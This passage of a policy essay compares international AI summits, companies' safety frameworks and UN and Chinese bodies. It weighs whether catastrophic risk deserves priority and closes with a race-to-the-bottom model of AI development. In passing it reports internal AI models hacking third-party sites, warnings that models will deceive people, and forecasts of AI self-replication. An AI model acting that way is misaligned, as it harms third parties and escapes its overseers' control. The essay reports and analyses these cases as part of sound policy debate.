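If so, India succeeded. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the text. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries when the text came out, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later counted 91 countries and organizations. The embassy's list includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Israel and Iran. A text acceptable to all of these governments was unlikely to require much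 of any of them, and according to Daily Sabah it contained no concrete commitments.

The American endorsement also helps to explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. The Trump administration evidently did not object to all AI summits or joint declarations, and would endorse a text that presented AI as an opportunity and left everything voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the summit where it endorsed the declaration, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

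### What the hosts gained

The Paris summit dropped severe risk as a topic a year before New Delhi, which dropped the remaining references to it. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, nevertheless described New Delhi as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits. Whether the hazards are theoretical is disputed, and some of those discussed at Bletchley, including AI that finds and exploits software flaws, were fairly practical by 2026.

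Each change of title suited the host. Britain has few frontier developers but many good researchers and diplomats, so a meeting on safety drew on its strengths. France has Mistral, a leading European developer, and wanted investors. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. India wanted both money and standing. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a $200 billion boost, along with hopes that countries other than the two AI powers could stop the benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. It described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

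Self-interest is only part of the explanation. Most of the 87 countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate, and a summit about pathogens and loss of control over AI models gives their ministers little to do. Widening the agenda tripled the number of governments taking part. Whether that was worth the loss of focus depends on how much priority severe risk deserves.

The next host, Switzerland, seems to want some of both. It will hold the Geneva AI Summit on June 21–22, 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which brings back the word "safe". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory for ten years, in charge of preparations. CERN is a useful precedent for the summit because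 scientists from rival countries have worked together there for decades.

Switzerland's own interest in the summit is Geneva's position as a center of diplomacy. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Nothing published so far shows that the summit will include a session on catastrophic risk. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries, listed the threats from AI as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

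The growing gaps between summits are also a problem. They have gone from about six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). At the current pace of AI development, two or three generations of models can easily come out between yearly meetings.

### What became of the promises

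The company commitments have the clearest record because they had a deadline. More companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty had not published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

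Of the others, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, listed Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as having published nothing. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline. IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had written about AI that runs on its devices, but neither document met the promise.

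So Chinese companies were not the only ones to break their word, but China's record is still worse than the West's. Its three signatories produced no frameworks, and several of its strongest developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, never joined. Some of these developers signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024, which may have seemed a more natural choice for a Chinese company.

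The twelve frameworks that did appear vary in quality, and none is very good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave them low scores against 65 criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural for a young field, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison. The more damaging finding is that the companies' wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The Seoul text had specifically said that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

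Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all since published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI and is therefore likely to judge companies severely, found that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

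The hardest promise companies made at Seoul, to hold back a dangerous model, has weakened at Anthropic, where it was once strongest. Anthropic had a framework before Seoul, and the pledge resembles it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, the same month as the New Delhi summit, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. There is a serious argument that a company that stops while its competitors continue may achieve little except losing its influence, but that argument applied equally well when sixteen companies signed the pledge in 2024.

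Even so, the commitments had some effect. Stelling and colleagues point out that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account and build them into reporting requirements. A legislator in 2025 could require companies to publish a document that many of them had already written. This is probably the most important practical result of the summit series, and it came more from companies and legislators than from the governments that met.

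The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten countries and the European Union announced their intention to cooperate. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and members have since tested models jointly. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement and evaluation. China has never been a member. For now the network connects mostly American allies, though it could one day give American and Chinese testers a common method.

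Governments kept their scientific promise better than their others. They backed and funded what became the International AI Safety Report, a careful account of catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues delivered an interim version for Seoul, a full report just before Paris and a second edition just before New Delhi. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration, both negotiated by governments, mentions the report.

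### The United Nations

Washington and Beijing have also competed for leadership on AI at the United Nations, though at first they supported each other's proposals. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. The resolutions covered only civilian AI and dealt mainly with development, so neither government had to make concessions.

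In August 2025 the General Assembly took a more contentious step and created two bodies, again without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. The countries that signed in Paris had already committed to starting both.

The United States turned against this work soon afterwards. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 for the panel's members, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That seems a strong description of a committee that can only publish reports, but the administration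 is concerned about where such bodies might lead and would prefer to stop them early. Days after the vote, the United States endorsed the declaration in New Delhi.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé. Roughly half as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A forum of this size gives small states a voice, but it is poorly suited to working out what two frontier powers should do about a dangerous model, especially when one of them objects to the forum.

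### China's organization in Shanghai

China has used the American withdrawal to build its own international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The other founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and a dozen Asian countries. Asia Times reported partnerships with 28 countries that month, which are probably the same agreement, counted without China.

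Unlike the AI summit series, this is an intergovernmental body with a treaty and a permanent headquarters. China says it aims to promote international cooperation and global governance of AI. Many members are probably attracted by access to Chinese models, training and infrastructure, which matter more to them than frontier safety. The body could still take up catastrophic risk later, and would find this easier than a new organization would because it already has staff and members. But China is the only founding member that is home to a leading frontier developer, and the United States is very unlikely to join. On severe risk, it therefore has the same gap as the American-led network of safety institutes, since each lacks the other superpower.

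### Trump and Xi at APEC

The two presidents set out their positions on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump said that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He then promised to block attempts to control or stifle it.

Reports of Trump's remarks at APEC differ on one word. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the Turkish for "globalist regulation". "Robust" would also cover strict domestic laws, while "globalist" covers only rules from abroad. "Globalist" fits better with what he told the United Nations in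 September, and the two words sound similar enough for a reporter to confuse them. He announced no new measure in either version.

Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His economic message, however, was mostly about growth. Prokerala reports that he urged APEC members to use AI to upgrade their industries, called for easier cross-border data flows, and offered $20 million to support APEC cooperation. Xi and Trump do differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because the international bodies Xi supports would impose few binding requirements on China's developers.

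The four AI summits held so far compare as follows.

| Summit | Place of severe risk | US signature | Chinese signature | Checkable commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | The main subject; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes | Yes | Another meeting in 2024, which took place |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | One of three priorities, with two dangerous abilities described | Yes | No | Company safety frameworks by the Paris summit; 12 of 20 companies had published by late 2025 |
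| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | A reference to the earlier summits | No | Yes | None on severe risk |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | None on severe risk |

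## Whether catastrophic risk should come first at summits

By the time governments met in New Delhi, severe risk had dropped out of their joint text. Many prominent AI researchers think it should have been the first item. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The harm could be very large and impossible to undo.
2. No country can prevent it alone.
3. Time at summits is scarce.
4. Summits can change what states and AI developers do.

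Nobody has published the argument in exactly this form, but people who want priority for catastrophic risk tend to rely on all four premises. They also need an unstated fifth, that an hour spent on catastrophic risk does more good than an hour spent on something else. Without it, the argument shows only that the subject deserves some summit time.

A rough calculation shows why supporters accept the fifth premise. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 100 million people and has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade. The expected loss is a million lives. If one meeting lowered the chance only slightly, to 0.99%, it would save 10,000 lives on average, a large benefit for so little effort. But someone who put the original chance at 0.01%, and expected the same proportional reduction, would estimate 100 lives saved. Nobody knows the size of the risk or how much a meeting would reduce it,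 and the result depends on both.

### Who is asking for priority

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said after the Paris summit that leaders needed to take AI's major risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Some Chinese scientists are just as worried. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a warning from Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". It also reports that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI wants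 an international halt to superintelligence development, so it had a reason to collect the most encouraging quotations.

Bengio, Yao, Zeng and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Russell wrote that world powers must make sure the development of highly capable AI is not the last event in human history. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning specific prohibitions on dangerous uses or behaviors of AI. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement.

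The organizers deliberately left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Their examples include AI that copies itself without permission and AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction, but also mass surveillance and the sexual exploitation of children. This breadth helped the call attract more than 300 prominent signatories, some better known for criticizing present harms, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence that they would all put catastrophe first. Z.ai signed as an organization, although it was among the companies that had failed to publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

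The Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025, is narrower and more drastic. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (text reproduced in plex 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*). The organizer, the Future of Life Institute, reported almost 65,000 signatures, again including Bengio, Russell and Yao. The statement does not mention summits, and a signatory could support it while wanting national legislatures to impose the ban.

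### How large and how permanent the harm could be

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case against the first premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that by far the most speculative risk they consider is catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question.

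They expect ordinary caution to catch a dangerous system early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important. They acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

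The asteroid 2024 YR4 is an awkward example for people who want leaders to spend less time on catastrophic AI risk, since astronomers kept measuring it because they didn't know whether the danger was real. AI is harder to measure because each new model may behave differently from the last. This seems like a reason for governments to pay for more testing.

Another problem is that the caution Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies mainly when an organization decides whether to trust a system with important work. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Those models caused trouble before any customer had adopted them. A skeptic could fairly reply that both companies then paused training and strengthened their safeguards, much as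 the robot's owner would have done. The incidents make it harder to believe that the risk is zero, but someone could still reasonably think it is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger objection about permanence, that some remedies could also do lasting damage. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and political power, perhaps permanently. This objection is serious for a ban or a licensing system, but it has little force against joint testing or a promise to report accidents, because neither requires anyone to monopolize AI.

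### Whether countries can protect themselves

The second premise looks secure for a pandemic but less secure for an ordinary accident. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a country carelessly adopts unsafe AI, most of the resulting accidents will happen there, so its government has its own reason to be careful. They compare this with nuclear power, which never led to an arms race as nuclear weapons did. But they explicitly exclude misuse and military AI, two of the main routes to catastrophe, from this argument.

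For misuse, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, proposes using AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A government could start most of this immediately, without a rival's agreement. They also note that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so any restriction on access delays misuse only briefly.

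But that last point also supports the premise. If a restriction in one country gains only a few months, a government that wants more time needs other countries to join it. Screening DNA orders has a similar weakness, because a buyer rejected by one company can try a supplier abroad. A hospital with excellent computer security would still fill with patients if a pathogen arrived from elsewhere.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He meant this as a reason to carry on. Taken at face value, it also describes a problem that the two governments could solve only together, since each would be waiting for the other. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute close to the Democratic Party, said the remark could mean that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation, or that Bessent had no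 intention of changing it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued that cooperation on shared dangers requires neither broad trust nor a compromise on national interests (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In the same article, Zhiqun Zhu of Bucknell University called agreement on where and how AI may be used, especially in security, "a tall order". No country can fully protect itself from these dangers, but the American and Chinese governments could both do far more at home than they have done.

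### Who else wants the time

When Trump and Xi meet, they have only a few hours, and AI competes for that time with Iran, tariffs and Taiwan. An AI summit lasts for days and has many parallel sessions, so there is usually room for another panel, but senior ministers' attention and space in the declaration are scarce.

Many people who study AI's present harms want summits to prioritize something other than catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, among other things, and argue that if AI is a normal technology, such harms matter far more than catastrophic ones. After the Paris summit, the directors of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed AI's environmental impact as a new subject for international politics (Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*). People can already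 observe many of these harms, and a summit that ignores them may lose the public's interest.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey to support this view. The survey was emailed to almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers in mid-2024, and the paper analyzes 4,260 responses. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and jobs. The paper concludes that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

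The data don't fully support that conclusion. A person's greatest worry is not necessarily the subject that most needs a summit, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry more about losing a job. Another 4% named alignment and control, which is nearly the same subject, and "malicious use" could cover anything from fraud to a bioweapon. The survey also came two years before the hacking incidents of July 2026. Still, the survey is good evidence that AI researchers as a whole are much less preoccupied with extinction than the famous signatories.

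Governments that put access and development first object for a different reason. In a country with too few doctors, slow access to medical AI could lead to deaths every year, whereas a pathogen made with AI may never exist. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, noted that some observers have called Western talk of doom a preoccupation of rich countries, and perhaps an attempt to hold back poorer ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), France moved the agenda towards openness and innovation at least partly to oppose the way the United States and Britain had turned AI into a security issue.

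Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris that Chinese policy aimed to balance encouraging innovation with reducing risk (Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025)). She also warned of geopolitical interference in scientific work, a danger that Western lists usually omit, and blamed it on American efforts to block China's technological progress. On the same panel, she and Bengio disagreed mainly over open-source AI, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Fu thought openness helped people find and fix dangers, while Bengio thought it also helped criminals. He conceded that problems were easier to spot in the Chinese company DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

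The American argument is that fear does harm by leading governments to write bad rules. JD Vance argued this in Paris. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) quotes a more recent version, a warning that "an FDA for AI" (approval before release, as for medicines) could make the United States lose the race with China. The best support for this argument is probably the history of encryption. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The same technology later made online banking possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. But governments at a summit can discuss a danger, or agree to exchange warnings about it, without regulating anybody or setting up an approval system.

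A partial answer to all these groups is that other forums already cover most of their subjects. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defense research institute, describes the narrow focus at Bletchley as a complement to wider work at the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. If the summit series covers the same subjects, severe risk may have no regular international forum of its own. This argument seems right for the AI summits but is weaker for meetings between the two presidents, whose other subjects also need their personal attention. The best use of a leaders' meeting may be five minutes on AI, enough for both to approve a text that officials have spent months preparing.

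### Whether summits change anything

The fourth premise has the most mixed evidence. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) published just before the Paris summit, gives the favorable account. It credits the first two summits with strengthening safety teams' position inside AI companies and giving companies a deadline for their safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI then built on those commitments. The memo drew on a workshop with organizers of the earlier summits, who know what happened but are not neutral about their own events.

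The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines in New Delhi, but the declaration there contained none. Many of the companies that made the Seoul commitments missed their deadline. A summit can also move attention away from severe risk, as the Paris summit did.

Supporters reply that governments have controlled dangerous technologies before. The organizers point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with Cold War enemies as members, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But the biological convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program after joining it. The organizers also cite the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which many countries concluded without the largest military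 powers. A frontier AI treaty without those powers would leave out nearly all the major developers.

Summits have changed what some companies publish and what officials work on, but nobody has shown that a summit has stopped a developer from building or releasing a dangerous model. This record is enough to justify modest, specific requests, but it gives little reason to be confident that a longer discussion of catastrophe would produce restraint.

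### Four disagreements that people run together

Arguments about priority often mix up how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen, whether a summit is the right place to deal with it, and who gains from putting it on the agenda. People can agree on one of these and disagree on the rest.

The likelihood of catastrophe gets most of the attention and may be the hardest question to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the two camps to keep disagreeing because they start from different views of how technology develops. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes their claims about slow diffusion and limits on the speed of AI progress. It also rejects their view that people can control advanced AI well enough without aligning it. If experts are unlikely to agree, governments that wait for a consensus may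 never get one.

Which measures make sense depends on how much time governments have. In twenty years they could fund research and negotiate a treaty, but in two they might manage only a list of emergency contacts. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set a 2026 deadline partly because forecasters' median estimate was that AI could copy itself across the internet unaided by 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly, but their follow-up essay makes an exception for misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI.

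Someone very worried about catastrophic risk might still not want presidents to discuss it. Malaysia's minister Gobind Singh Deo said in New Delhi that regulations exist only on paper unless a dedicated agency enforces them (Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*). A government that took his advice would build the agency first. But the Center for American Progress wanted ministers to discuss loss of control in their September talks, and Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on it after meeting later that month. It warned both sides against using up the ministers' time on export controls and the copying of American models.

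Suspicion about who gains is common in all the camps. Poorer countries suspect rich ones of protecting their lead, and critics of large companies suspect those companies of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. Before the September talks, Chinese state television asked Washington to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. These suspicions are sometimes correct, but a danger can be real even if someone gains from the response to it. A rule against releasing the weights of a model that can design pathogens might prevent a pandemic and also make money for the American companies that sell access to closed models.

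### What people in the two countries think

In surveys, Americans consistently report more worry about AI than Chinese respondents do. None of the surveys below included a question about whether catastrophic risk should come first at a summit, so they provide only indirect evidence on this issue.

The best-designed comparison comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, and asked which of each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely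 to choose a proposal if it promoted safety.

Americans clearly preferred safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). People in most of the other countries favored international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Public support for international regulation is therefore among the weakest in the two countries that most need to cooperate.

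"Safety" in this experiment meant protecting people from AI harms at work, in policing and in war. A respondent might have been thinking of an unfair dismissal, so the result does not show public demand for summits on extinction. Most summit delegates are highly educated, well-paid professionals, and the researchers also found that people in these groups favored safety less strongly than others did.

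The other surveys differ in method and date, so the gaps between the countries are more informative than the exact percentages. KPMG's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey, run with the University of Melbourne, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Lawfare reports its figures for China and the United States. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) covers Generation Z, people born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Corvino and Li surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and compared their answers with those of American adults in a 2023 YouGov poll.

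| Survey | Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025; 2,012 Americans and 2,036 Chinese | Should regulation promote safety or innovation? | Safety | No significant preference |
| KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 35% yes | 69% yes |
| GlobeScan, published May 2026 | Are AI's dangers "very serious"? (Generation Z only) | 40% yes | 13% yes |
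| Corvino and Li, April 2024; 1,028 Chinese students | Should the world pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 58–61% yes (YouGov) | 35% yes |
| Corvino and Li, as above | Could AI threaten humanity's survival? | 44% very or somewhat likely (YouGov) | 17% agreed |

Chinese people can be optimistic about AI and still want rules. In the student survey, 85% wanted their government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both answers match the government's position, and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have answered cautiously. The students were also an elite group whose views may differ a lot from those of other Chinese people.

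Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* gives another reason to be careful with these figures. People who lived through China's mass layoffs in the 1990s may embrace a new technology because they fear being left behind, and this fear can look like optimism in a poll.

There is even less evidence on researchers in the two countries. Of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey who named a country, a quarter worked in the United States and only 8% in China. The questionnaire was only in English, and the published results don't report the two groups separately. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Yao's or Zeng's statements that Chinese AI researchers in general want catastrophic risk at the top of the agenda, or from Fu's teasing that they don't.

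### Dividing the work

One compromise is for large forums to handle development and present harms while a small group of AI powers handles severe risk. Velasco and colleagues proposed a version of this for the AI summit series in a memo. Bengio, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua were among the thirty co-authors, although according to the memo the co-authors did not all agree with every recommendation.

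A core group would handle advanced AI and meet between the yearly summits. Membership might depend on a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulations. Leading companies would also take part, possibly only as observers. A much larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public, and the host would choose its agenda. The memo calls these groups Track 1 and Track 2, though the terms usually mean something different in diplomacy.

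The case for a small group is mostly practical. Officials are more likely to discuss a dangerous model frankly with five other governments than with 170. However, the group must contain the right members. The discussion of model testing at Bletchley was small and focused, but China was not in it. The bilateral AI dialogue includes both main powers but leaves out Britain, France and South Korea, which have hosted summits and have their own expertise.

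The memo's plan would disadvantage states outside the core group. They would have no vote on how much risk was acceptable, even though a pandemic or a failure of the financial system would affect them too. They would also lose influence over the summit series, because only core members could host a summit or choose the next host, and a committee of core members would run the series. Political declarations would focus on advanced AI, so the larger group might sign very little despite extensive discussion.

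Rules on open-weight models could do the most harm to countries outside the core group. A developer in Kenya or Indonesia can download a Chinese model today and adapt it cheaply. If the core group decided that such releases had become too dangerous, that developer would lose access without having been represented in the decision. The division of labor would also fail in this case, because the larger forum might be promoting open models to support development at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the two views of AI is unlikely to work because a measure that reduces one set of risks can worsen the other, as could happen here.

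They identify some measures that help on either view, including transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. A core group that started with those would take less away from everyone else. It could also publish its test methods, which would suit a country such as Singapore. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo said in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch, that smaller states needed rigorous testing and safety standards that work across borders. Velasco and colleagues recommend regular contact with the United Nations, which would at least let excluded governments ask questions. A stronger safeguard would be to give those governments a formal chance to object before the core group adopted any limit on models they use.

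## Whether safety conflicts with competition and innovation

Governments often assume that making AI safer means developing it more slowly. Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the United States did not want to "stifle innovation" and had to find the combination that gave the most innovation and the most safety, according to The Daily Signal. Some precautions do slow a developer down, but others are almost no burden, and a few make the developer more competitive. It is therefore hard to say whether safety and competition conflict without considering a specific measure.

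### Three ways safety can affect speed

- Each costs the other. A precaution takes time, staff or computing power that could have gone into a better model. In late 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
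- Each helps the other. Guarding a model's weights against theft keeps a dangerous tool from criminals and a valuable one from competitors.
- They are largely independent. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. A general might disagree if waiting for a human costs a few seconds in battle, but the understanding doesn't limit how fast either country can build better models.

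A safety precaution can burden one country's developers but not the other's. In 2026 the American government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress pointed out that Chinese open-weight models were exempt from the voluntary testing framework. American companies still had the strongest public models at the end of the year, so a lead of many months can apparently survive a delay of a few weeks.

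Competition can also make developers more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. He also concedes that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

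### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of the opposite process, a race to the bottom. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

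The winner's AI then works safely with probability s, which depends only on the winner's precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its precaution depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

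s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The second team can overtake only by cutting its own precaution below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most s − Δ. Its expected payoff from staying behind is s(1 − e), which is better as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes as much precaution as it can without tempting the second team to overtake.

Suppose there are two teams and their enmity, e, is 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, the leader takes a precaution of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, its rival could win with a precaution of just under 0.2. The rival would do so because its expected payoff would be almost 0.2, compared with 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can take a precaution of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. A lead of 0.5 or more allows complete precaution.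 If the teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), leads of 0.1 and 0.4 give disaster chances of 90% and 60%.

The model also covers teams that know less. In the table, n is the number of teams and x is a team's own capability. The percentages come from putting n = 2 and μ = 1 into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | Precaution (maximum 1) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
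|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. Knowing about rivals' progress increases it, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Having more competitors usually increases it too. When the teams are bitter enemies and know nothing of each other's progress, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

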